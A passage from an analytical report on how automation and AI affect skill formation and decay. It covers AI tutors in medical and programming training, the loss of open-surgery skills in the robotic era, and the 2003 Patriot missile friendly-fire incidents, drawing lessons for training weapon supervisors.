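Feedback also has to be correct. In a 2026 experiment that Tsim and colleagues describe, medical students who received misleading explanations from an AI made less accurate diagnoses than students who received no explanation. Their confidence also no longer matched their accuracy. A trainee who learns from misleading explanations could end up mis-skilled, with a faulty ability they don't realize is faulty.

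An AI that gives the answer at the start can keep learners from attempting the problem themselves. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, much as Fan does, that a tool that tries, fails and revises for learners may keep them from developing an ability.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software engineers, who had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using a code library that was new to them. Half of them had a chatbot that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the chatbot group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the engineers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. Within the chatbot group, average scores for different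 patterns of use ranged from 24% to 39% among those who relied on it to write or repair their code, and from 65% to 86% among those who asked it about concepts or had it explain the code. The two people with the highest average had it write the code first and then questioned it until they understood. Each pattern involved only two to seven people, who had chosen it themselves, so the differences may partly reflect how curious they were.

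The example of those two engineers suggests that people can still learn after seeing the answer first if they then work to understand it, though most people in a hurry probably won't do that work. The experiment also can't show that the order alone explains why AI helped the surgical students and hurt the engineers, because the tasks, tests and AI systems were all different.

The mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues came closer to isolating the difference. Students whose AI tutor gave only hints avoided the later loss but did no better than students who never had AI, so withholding the answer may prevent harm without improving skill.

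The residents in Brescia generally preferred to see the AI's score after they had formed their own opinion. A training system for weapon supervisors could likewise have trainees identify the aircraft in a recorded radar track before showing them what it really was. The recordings would have to be of aircraft whose identity somebody had since confirmed. If the system could show only its own classification, trainees would learn to agree with it even when it was wrong.

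### How long the gains last

Researchers have followed these gains only briefly. The 2025 McGill trial took place in a single 90-minute session. In the 2022 trial, the realistic operation was the last part of the training exercise. The engineers took their quiz within minutes of finishing the task, so their result doesn't show what either group would have remembered a month later. Since people forget new skills quickly at first, a same-day test may make a gain look larger than it will be in practice.

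None of the McGill students operated on a patient. Fazlollahi and colleagues cite research showing that simulator training can improve performance in the operating room, but this is evidence for simulators in general, and an AI tutor that makes students slower as well as more careful might have a different effect. Giglio and colleagues say their laboratory is preparing studies with neurosurgery residents and with animal tissue, which would be closer to real surgery.

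These students were also beginners with a lot to learn, so they could improve quickly. For experienced clinicians, the most relevant evidence is still the Japanese colonoscopy study, but its better endoscopists might have improved without AI. So AI feedback can probably help a new weapon supervisor learn, but there is much less reason to think it would help an experienced one improve.

### Trainees who have always had AI

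Some of the warnings about never-skilling in medicine are only opinion. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* (2026), for example, says that relying too much on AI could be especially harmful early in a doctor's career, when clinical skills come from experience. The article lists its evidence as Level V (expert opinion), the lowest level on the usual scale.

Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning in it. They also cite a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees used AI tools for work such as clinical decisions, writing and research, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI. Many trainees are therefore at risk of failing to learn something because they use AI, though these figures don't measure how many have.

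The experiments with engineers and mathematics students are better evidence that never-skilling can happen, because both compared people who had AI while learning with people who did not. However, neither experiment involved learning medicine, and both covered only a short period. Evidence from medicine is less worrying so far but also weaker. The Norwegian colonoscopy study found no loss of skill among inexperienced endoscopists, but it had no comparison group.

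Regular tests without AI would show a hospital whether its trainees were still learning. To find out whether AI was holding them back, researchers would have to assign new trainees at random to learn with or without it, then test everyone unaided at the end of training. This would be difficult in a hospital because training takes years, the AI would change in the meantime, and patients might object if their doctor wasn't allowed to use it. An armed force could run such a trial more easily, because it can train new weapon supervisors in groups on simulators and decide which groups see the machine's answers.

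## Robotic surgery and the decline of open operating

Surgeons have three main ways to remove a gallbladder. In *open* surgery, they cut open the abdomen and work inside it with their hands. In *laparoscopic* surgery, they put a camera and long, thin instruments through a few small cuts and watch their work on a screen. *Robotic* surgery also uses small cuts, but mechanical arms hold the camera and instruments, and the surgeon moves the arms from a console a short distance from the patient.

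Most surgical robots do very little by themselves. The arms follow the surgeon's hand movements, and the surgeon decides what to cut. In its instructions for recording operations, ACGME, the council that accredits American training programs for doctors, gives the example of a senior surgeon who performs an entire prostate removal from the console while the trainee assists at the patient's side.

Robotic surgery is useful here as an example of a fallback skill going out of use. It can't show whether people lose judgment when a machine judges for them, because a surgical robot is more a new tool than a machine that takes over decisions. If a surgeon working through small cuts encounters heavy bleeding or can't make out the anatomy, the usual remedy is to *convert*, which means opening the abdomen and finishing the operation by hand. Surgeons now get much less practice at this.

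### Fewer open operations in training

Surgical trainees in the United States, called residents, log their operations. *The Rise of Minimally Invasive Surgery* (St John, Caturegli and colleagues, 2020) compared the average logs of general surgery residents over 16 years.

| Operations per resident | Open, 2003–04 | Open, 2018–19 | Laparoscopic, 2003–04 | Laparoscopic, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
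| Gallbladder removal | 13 | 8 | 91 | 122 |
| Colon surgery | 48 | 35 | 4 | 26 |
| Appendix removal | 29 | 5 | 18 | 66 |
| Groin hernia repair | 48 | 46 | 12 | 40 |

Most of the decline in open gallbladder removal came before robotic surgery, with the arrival of laparoscopy. In *Who will be able to perform open biliary surgery in 2025?*, Sirinek, Willis and Schwesinger (2016) counted the open gallbladder removals residents performed at two teaching hospitals. Residents who graduated in the 1980s, before laparoscopy, had done 70.4 on average. The average fell to 22.4 in the first decade of laparoscopy and to 3.6 between 2004 and 2013, or 10.2 in that last period if operations at affiliated hospitals are included.

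Some residents do far fewer open gallbladder removals than average. In ACGME's *Surgery Case Logs National Data Report* (2019), the average is 8.4 with a standard deviation of 5, so a resident one standard deviation below the average had done about three in all of their training. Residents in the report also averaged 34.9 open operations on the colon or rectum, 22.9 open explorations of the abdomen and 18.9 open removals of small bowel. They had opened many abdomens, but had seldom freed an inflamed gallbladder from the bile duct and blood vessels beside it without a camera and long instruments.

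St John and colleagues left out robotic operations, which have since become much more common. Robotic use in American gallbladder removals grew more than six-fold between 2018 and 2025, according to Truveta's *Rising use of robotic-assisted surgery in hysterectomy, cholecystectomy, and inguinal hernia repair* (2026). In some countries, robotic surgery has nearly replaced other kinds of surgery for prostate cancer. *Disproportionate expansion of radical prostatectomy among older men in Japan* reports that open operations fell from 5,135 in 2016 to 698 in 2024, while robotic ones rose from 13,415 to 27,911, or 94.5% of the total. More recent American logs, from gynecology, follow the same pattern. *Case Log Trends of Graduating Obstetrics and Gynecology Residents* found that between 2018 and 2024, residents did more hysterectomies by laparoscopy and fewer through the abdomen or vagina.

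Residents can also get less practice at part of an operation even as they perform the operation more often. *Failing to prepare*, a 2025 analysis of national logs, found that the average resident's gallbladder removals rose from 123.9 to 143 in the decade to 2022–23. The number in which the resident X-rayed the bile ducts to check the anatomy before cutting fell from 25.1 to 21.6.

The training rules have encouraged the shift. Trinity Health Michigan's *2024-2025 Graduating Resident Class ACGME Defined Category Case Numbers* (2025) lists national minimums of 100 basic and 75 complex laparoscopic operations. Its only minimum specifically for open surgery is five chest operations. St John and colleagues argue that residents now need a minimum for open cases as well. They also point out that residents record their cases inconsistently and that a log doesn't show how much of an operation the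 resident did. Logs therefore measure practice only roughly, and skill less accurately still.

### When surgeons have to open the abdomen

Open gallbladder surgery is rare even in urgent cases, which tend to be more difficult. *A retrospective study of laparoscopic, robotic-assisted, and open emergent/urgent cholecystectomy* identified 233,945 urgent gallbladder removals in an American hospital database from 2017 to 2020, of which only 2,687 (1.1%) were open. At that rate, a surgeon who did 100 a year would do about one open. More than half of the open patients were 65 or older, compared with about a third of all patients, so the remaining open operations are probably harder than average. Bainbridge's complaint about automated plants applies here too, because surgeons used to learn open technique on easy gallbladders and now have to use it mainly on difficult ones.

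Conversion is more common in some hospitals. *The robotic era* covers 636 gallbladder removals at a Los Angeles veterans' hospital between 2013 and 2025. Surgeons started 345 of them laparoscopically and converted 41, or 12%. By 2022 they were using the robot for every gallbladder removal, and the study lists no conversions among the robotic operations. At the 12% rate, surgeons would have converted about 20 of the 168 operations in the fully robotic period. The robot may have let them finish difficult cases through small cuts. But the hospital did not assign patients to one method or the other at random, and surgeons, patients and other treatments may all have changed over twelve years.

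A resident who trained only at that hospital after 2022 would never have seen an open gallbladder removal there or needed to perform one.

It is hard to tell from patients' outcomes whether surgeons have become worse at open surgery. Patients generally do worse after a conversion to open surgery than after an operation that went to plan, but the surgeon converted because something was already wrong. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* offers indirect evidence, reporting that bile duct injuries became less common in open operations. They should have become more common if surgeons were losing their open skills and only the hardest patients were still having open surgery. The decline in injuries is reassuring about the surgeons who do open operations now, though many of them probably trained when open surgery was routine, and hospitals may send the worst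 cases to their most experienced surgeons.

The evidence on recent graduates is weaker still. In a survey that the American College of Surgeons described in January 2026, senior surgeons judged more than half of their younger colleagues unprepared for independent practice. The survey asked about readiness in general, and older professionals often judge younger ones harshly. St John and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 77% of final-year residents planned further specialist training, and lack of confidence was among the main reasons. A proper test would have recent and older graduates do the same open operation on a model or animal tissue, and have assessors score recordings without knowing who had operated. If the recent graduates did worse, that would point to never-skilling rather than skill decay.

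### Less time at the controls

Residents can also have trouble learning the new technique. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn to work with new technology, spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five American hospitals and interviewed surgeons and residents at 13 others. He reported the results in *Shadow Learning* (2018).

In open surgery, a senior surgeon needs an assistant. A resident starts by holding tissue out of the way and watching closely, then takes over more of the operation as the surgeon comes to trust them. The robot removes the need for an assistant because it lets a single surgeon do the bulk of each operation, as Beane explains in Robohub's *Beyond safety*. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) notes that the robot also separates the teacher and the trainee, with one at the console and the other often beside the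 patient. When residents get a turn at the console, the senior surgeon can take the controls back, according to Beane (2018). "Residents get ten to twenty times less practice," he told UC Santa Barbara.

Only a minority of the residents became competent, and they did it largely by bending the rules. They concentrated on robotic surgery early, at the expense of their general training. They rehearsed away from the operating room, although their teachers valued practice on real cases. They also operated near the limit of their ability with little expert supervision, when hospital policy required more. Nobody punished or forbade these practices, but Beane argues that they produced surgeons who were too narrowly specialized, and too few experts to meet demand.

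The shortage of practice looks less severe in national logs. In ACGME's *Urology Case Logs National Data Report* (2019), residents graduating in 2018–19 had taken part in an average of 176.4 robotic operations and recorded themselves as the surgeon in 132.7. Beane also studied mainly urology, though somewhat earlier, and the two accounts are compatible because a resident can claim credit as surgeon after doing only part of an operation at the console. Over 130 operations, a resident who controls the robot for 15 minutes each time gets about 33 hours of practice, compared with 260 hours at two hours each time. The number of robotic operations residents recorded as surgeon also varied widely, from 51 or fewer for the bottom tenth to at least 231 for the top tenth.

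Novices' access to robotic operations is still limited in many places. In *Current training landscape for novice robotic surgeons*, an international survey, respondents most often said that novices could train on 20–30% of their hospital's robotic cancer operations. Simulators could supply some of the missing practice, perhaps with AI tutors like the ones at McGill.

Beane relied on observation and interviews, not a test of skill, and studied only one make of robot. But his explanation, that residents lost practice because the senior surgeon no longer needed their help, doesn't depend on the robot making any decisions. A weapon system that let one officer do the work of a crew could have the same effect by removing the junior jobs in which future supervisors would have learned.

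### Whether skill carries over from one technique to another

How much the decline of open surgery matters depends on how well a surgeon trained on the robot can open the abdomen and continue the operation. Knowledge of anatomy and of when to stop should carry over well. The hand skills are less similar, because surgeons feel tissue directly in open surgery but work from a camera image in laparoscopic and robotic surgery.

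Skill in laparoscopic surgery evidently did not fully protect patients when surgeons switched to the robot. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* compared 15,145 robotic gallbladder removals with 622,620 laparoscopic ones from 2010 to 2019. Surgeons injured the bile duct less often as they gained experience with the robot, but the study estimated that they would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of laparoscopy. Most of them had presumably removed many gallbladders laparoscopically already, and their robotic patients were less likely to have acute inflammation, which should have made the work easier.

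The figure of 300 to 450 operations is very uncertain. About 4,400 surgeons did the robotic operations, an average of three or four each, and 87% did fewer than ten. At most 50 could have reached 300 operations in the data. The robot itself might also have caused some of the injuries. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found similar overall complication rates for the two techniques. Much of the skill therefore probably carries over, and the gap is probably in one dangerous part of the operation.

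This evidence concerns a move between laparoscopic and robotic surgery, which both use small cuts. Switching from the robot to open surgery is a bigger change, and the surgeon has to make it in the middle of an operation that is going badly. To measure directly how skills transfer, researchers could train beginners in one technique and test them in all three before and after.

Laparoscopy may itself become a fallback skill in time. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, reports concern that residents who spend more time on the robot will learn less laparoscopy. It finds that residents in structured programs can take part in robotic gallbladder removal without increasing complications. It recommends that programs judge residents by demonstrated proficiency, not by number of cases alone.

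### When losing a fallback skill is acceptable

One reading of this evidence is that surgeons are giving up a skill they will still need. *The Future Is Bright for Women in Urologic Oncology* (2026), a study of nearly 55,000 operations, describes open skills as essential for complex cancer cases and notes that residents get less and less exposure to them. Nobody can schedule the emergencies that force a surgeon to switch to open surgery, so a surgeon who lacks the skill may only find out during one.

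Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried about younger colleagues who had trained in laparoscopic and robotic surgery and did not know how to open an abdomen to deal with complications (Tanner, 2026, *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*). He now thinks the loss of this skill has turned out to be harmless. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said in November 2026, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can handle many of those complications through small cuts. He added that the profession has to work toward such solutions.

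Chehade gave no figures. The Los Angeles hospital fits his account, but the 2,687 open operations in the national database show that the need had not vanished by 2020. Both readings can be partly right, and which matters more depends on quantities that one can at least try to estimate. Let *p* be the share of operations that need the fallback skill, *s* the share of those in which a specialist who has it can take over in time, and *h* the extra harm when a surgeon without the skill has to manage alone. Then

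expected extra harm per operation = p × (1 − s) × h

Letting most surgeons lose their skill at open surgery is acceptable if it does less harm than keeping them all in practice. Keeping them in practice takes training time they could spend on the techniques they use every day, and opening abdomens just for practice would harm patients.

Suppose 1,000 surgeons do 100,000 urgent gallbladder removals a year, and 1.1% of the patients, or 1,100 people, need open surgery. Suppose also that a patient's risk of dying is 5 percentage points higher with a surgeon who is out of practice (this number is invented). If no specialist is ever available, about 55 more patients die each year. If specialists can take over in nine cases out of ten, about five or six more die.

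Relying on specialists also makes the skill easier to maintain. If 1,000 surgeons shared the 1,100 open operations, each would do about one a year, which is unlikely to keep anyone proficient, whereas 50 specialists would each do 22.

Urology seems to be moving this way. Shukla, Hyman and colleagues (2024), in *Urologic oncology case volume among early career urologists*, examined the logs of 4,166 urologists between 2003 and 2019. Of those with a fellowship in cancer surgery, 72.5% had performed an open bladder removal, compared with 30.0% of the rest. For open prostate removal the figures were 42.1% and 26.9%, so most of the specialists had not done one in the period they logged. *The preparedness of urologists to manage cardiopulmonary arrest during robot-assisted surgery*, a small survey, found that 48% of 50 urologists said they never used open surgery for prostate or kidney cancer.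 If open operations become rare enough, even specialists will lack practice, and a hospital that relies on them may have no practised surgeon to call.

Specialists also have to arrive in time. A surgeon who expects a difficult operation can refer the patient elsewhere, but one who has accidentally cut an artery needs a specialist already in the building. The arrangement also works better when emergencies happen one at a time. If a software fault stopped every robot of one make at the same time, hospitals could postpone most of their operations, but the patients already in surgery would all need help at once.

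Weapon supervision does badly on most of these points. An enemy can deliberately cause failures, including many at once, so an estimate of *p* from past experience may be far too low. The harm from a mistaken attack is death, often of several people. With ten seconds to decide, no specialist can take over unless one is already at the console. An armed force could put an expert on every shift, but it would still need a way to keep that expert in practice.

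## Patriot missile crews: a weapon already supervised by people

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defense system, and soldiers have supervised it since 1984. A typical battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, and 18 countries operate the system, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. The Army first designed it to shoot down aircraft and later upgraded it to hit ballistic missiles as well. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews destroyed two friendly aircraft. The inquiries that followed provide unusually detailed evidence about how people supervise a weapon.

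### What the machine does and what the crew decides

Patriot's radar detects an object, and its computer tracks the object and uses its flight path and other characteristics to classify it, for instance as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds what it knows from outside the system, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and applies the rules of engagement. An operator must authorize firing in *semi-automatic* mode, while in *automatic* mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

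*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. Commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to identify. Its automatic mode is also mostly all or nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

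When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. The Army left the war with great confidence in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper that applied research on automation to air defense. He urged system and training developers to be cautious, but he says his warning had no effect.

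### The British Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when an American Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries.

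The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed the symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol indicated that the missile was heading straight for the battery. The crew checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defense. The crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

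The Tornado had not replied because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, so it could not try that signal. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. This left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped the crew recognize the track as friendly.

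Patriot's computer also used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fit these criteria. If the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training concentrated on recognizing generic threats and paid little attention to false alarms.

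The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of them outside the crew's control. US Central Command, which ran the American investigation, found no negligence by the crew and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

These soldiers seem never to have learned to question a track that met all the criteria, which is closer to never-skilling than to skill decay. The inquiry described them as fully trained, and nothing in the British account suggests that they could once spot a false track and had forgotten how.

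### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq, when Patriot missiles destroyed one of them and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The two public accounts of how this happened are hard to reconcile.

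The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary Central Command released of its investigation. One battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and notified the command center, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front detected the plane, made the same mistake, and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. As the reports accumulated, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command center then ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a much faster missile.

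In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track; the radar had not mistaken the plane for a missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order alone made the first available launcher fire. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

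If Central Command is right, several people misjudged a track together, each reassured by the others. They may have treated related evidence as independent, like the radiologists who counted one shadow twice. If Hawley is right, the officer did not know or forgot what the automation would do next, much as the Asiana pilots did. Even an officer who is excellent at telling planes from missiles could make that mistake.

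The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considered that judgment hindsight. A Central Command spokeswoman told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Neither account gives the time available for a decision.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defense. The batteries launched no more missiles during that campaign. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Commanders had responded to two failures of supervision partly by taking the decision to fire away from the crews, who would then get less practice making it.

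### Two wrong targets in eleven engagements

Patriot also did its intended job of defending against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defense secretary, found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. They certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as destroyed.

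Two of the eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. Many of those flights may never have come near a battery, and with so few engagements, the underlying share of wrong ones could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%. Even so, a crew could reasonably come to trust the system because it engaged so few friendly aircraft, even though almost a fifth of the targets it identified for engagement were the wrong ones.

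The Defense Science Board blamed three shortcomings. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board's task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air defense systems shared little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its crews were trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

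More control helps only if the operators have the judgment to use it. The Army next asked Hawley to study whether they had it.

### Hawley on trust, drill and turnover

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect anyone to stay vigilant for long over a quiet automated system, which fits the experiments on complacency. He also thinks the way the Army prepared its crews made the problem worse.

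Before the war, the Army expected crews to trust Patriot without question. Hawley would instead have them build trust through experience, learning when the system is reliable and when it needs checking. For example, a crew might learn to accept a ballistic missile track detected by several radars but to question one that appears on a single radar near other electronic equipment.

Training was short and aimed to certify soldiers for an operational crew. The Army's board of inquiry criticized its emphasis on "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking and problem solving. Instructors judged trainees by whether they carried out procedures correctly. Hawley argues that such training makes people brittle in the same way as the software, able to handle expected cases but not unusual ones. This would defeat the purpose of having a supervisor, since the crew would tend to fail in the same cases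 as the machine.

The Army also reduced its crews' experience and training after 1991. Hawley found that ordinary personnel practices still moved soldiers out of hands-on jobs before they became proficient. He believes that automation often increases the expertise an operator needs, because someone who intervenes has to understand both the air battle and how the software will respond. In his view, a system whose crew lacks the training to do this is in effect fully automatic, even with a person at the console.

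He does not oppose automation, and he thinks too little trust in it can also be dangerous, because a crew that insists on checking each missile may be overwhelmed if dozens arrive at once. He also does not think simulators fully solve the problem, because the extreme situations in which a crew most needs to step in are the hardest to train for.

These conclusions are credible because Hawley had issued his warning in a paper eleven years before the shootdowns. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". But Hawley describes *Patriot Wars* as "a mostly personal story", and it contains no test scores. He says operators removed from direct control may lose proficiency, but he cites pilots as evidence rather than measurements of Patriot crews.

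### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

By the end of 2004 the Army had announced satellite radio links to give battalions a better picture of the airspace, better software for identifying and classifying objects, and revised procedures. It also accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. Training now included incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught soldiers how to query the system to confirm or reject its classification of a track. But the Army had not made training much longer. It had mostly added material to old courses and had not yet adopted the new approaches people had recommended.

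The best outside evidence on the results comes from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, which assesses each major Patriot upgrade. In a report on an earlier upgrade, DOT&E concluded that the system's complexity "has exceeded the current operator capabilities and training". In *Patriot*, its report on a test that ended in January 2013, the office found that training "remains inadequate to prepare operators for complex Patriot engagements". It had reached the same conclusion in the two previous tests.

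The 2013 report also supports Hawley's complaint about turnover. Before the test, the Army had transferred many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. This left the unit with many inexperienced users and large differences in skill between soldiers.

In the next major test, Patriot successfully engaged all five targets, but DOT&E again found the training inadequate for complex engagements, a long-standing problem. After analyzing the results, DOT&E also reported new problems in how the system and its operators worked together. These tests were over by early 2018, so they can't show how well today's crews perform.

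They also don't show that crews got worse, because the office published no crew scores, the software changed between tests, and training could have been improving even if it was inadequate every time. Hawley adds that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no count, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer.

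The flight tests measure whether the system can intercept its targets. In the five tests that DOT&E reported for fiscal year 2013, it intercepted four ballistic missiles and three cruise missiles. A crew could score perfectly by firing at everything. To test the judgment that failed in 2003, the Army would also need friendly aircraft that look hostile. DOT&E did recommend testing Patriot in exercises with many types of aircraft. It also wanted targets launched unannounced within a long period, so the crew would have to wait for them as it would in war.

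The findings about Patriot crews therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Two of eleven engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft | A count of engagements |
| The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide, and its battery lacked some IFF codes | Physical evidence and witness statements |
| The Army taught crews to trust the system too much | The judgment of the inquiries and of Hawley |
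| Training does not prepare crews for complex engagements | DOT&E's assessment of repeated tests, without published crew scores |
| Soldiers leave the job before they become proficient | Hawley's observation, with one supporting case from DOT&E |
| Supervisors need more expertise than manual operators | Hawley's professional judgment and his reading of earlier research |

### Trust and knowledge of AI

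*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, suggests that teaching crews a little about automation may not be enough to keep them from trusting it too much. About 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice, which for some came from an AI.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, but this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. A weapon supervisor who has taken only a short course could therefore trust the machine too much.

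The experiment can't show that a course would have this effect, because Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in what they knew. Their participants were also members of the public answering a survey, under no threat of attack. The result is a reason to test trainees' reliance on the machine at several stages of a course rather than assume it improves steadily.

### What US policy requires of operators

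The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a directive that took effect on January 25, 2023, sets American rules for weapons like Patriot. It replaced a 2012 directive and distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, from autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets themselves once someone has activated them. Patriot's semi-automatic mode resembles a semi-autonomous weapon, while its automatic mode resembles an autonomous weapon supervised by an operator who can intervene.

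The directive requires that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no formal definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. Commanders and operators must also use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, as the US Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains.

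On training, the directive makes the armed services responsible for ensuring that operators and commanders understand a system's capabilities and limits. This is a general duty, unlike the aviation rule under which pilots lose permission to fly on instruments after six months without practice. Hawley's experience gives some reason to doubt that general duties change much. For about twenty years, air defense systems had operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. He writes that developers and users considered the requirement met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

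The directive's wording may have changed since then. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security discussed it, and the deadline fell in early September. A Senate committee also approved its own rules that summer, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The yearly review is meant to keep up with advances in AI, but the Pentagon would also have to test its operators to learn whether their judgment was getting better or worse.

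### The missing before-and-after test

None of these inquiries and test reports compares the same crew members' judgment before and after years of supervising Patriot, and no such comparison appears to be public. The 2003 investigations examined two engagements, and DOT&E examined whichever soldiers were in the test unit at the time. Because soldiers change jobs so often, many may leave before they have much expertise to lose. The Patriot record is therefore much better evidence that an army can fail to develop judgment than that supervision weakens it.

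The Army could check whether operators' skills decay by testing them when they qualify and every year afterward. In each test, operators would review recorded tracks with the computer's classification hidden and decide whether to engage each one. The tracks should include some aircraft with dead transponders and some false tracks caused by interference.

A simple count of errors would not be enough, because an operator can do worse in two different ways. One is to become readier to fire, which training that tells crews to engage early might cause. The other is to become less able to tell friend from enemy, which would be skill decay. Psychologists separate the two with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"):

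d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of hostile tracks the operator engages, F is the share of friendly tracks the operator engages, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the operator is better at telling hostile tracks from friendly ones. The figures below are invented.

| | Hostile tracks engaged | Friendly tracks engaged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
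| At qualification | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |
| Five years later, if readier to fire | 98% | 30% | 2.58 |
| Five years later, if less able to tell friend from enemy | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |

The operator in the second row engages three times as many friendly aircraft as before but distinguishes them from enemies just as well. New instructions about when to fire might be enough to correct this. The operator in the third row engages fewer friendly aircraft than the second but has lost skill, and would need practice at identifying tracks.

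The Army would need a comparison group that did not supervise Patriot between tests. It would also have to keep some operators in the job for several years, but Hawley thinks they need that long to become good at it anyway.

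## How supervising weapons differs from flying and diagnosis

Supervising weapons differs from flying and medicine in several ways, most of which make it harder to keep a skill or to notice its loss. One difference is that a supervisor who approves an attack on people on the ground may never learn whether the person it killed was a combatant. With aircraft, somebody can usually find out afterwards what the target was, which is why the Army could test Patriot operators on recorded tracks.

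### Feedback

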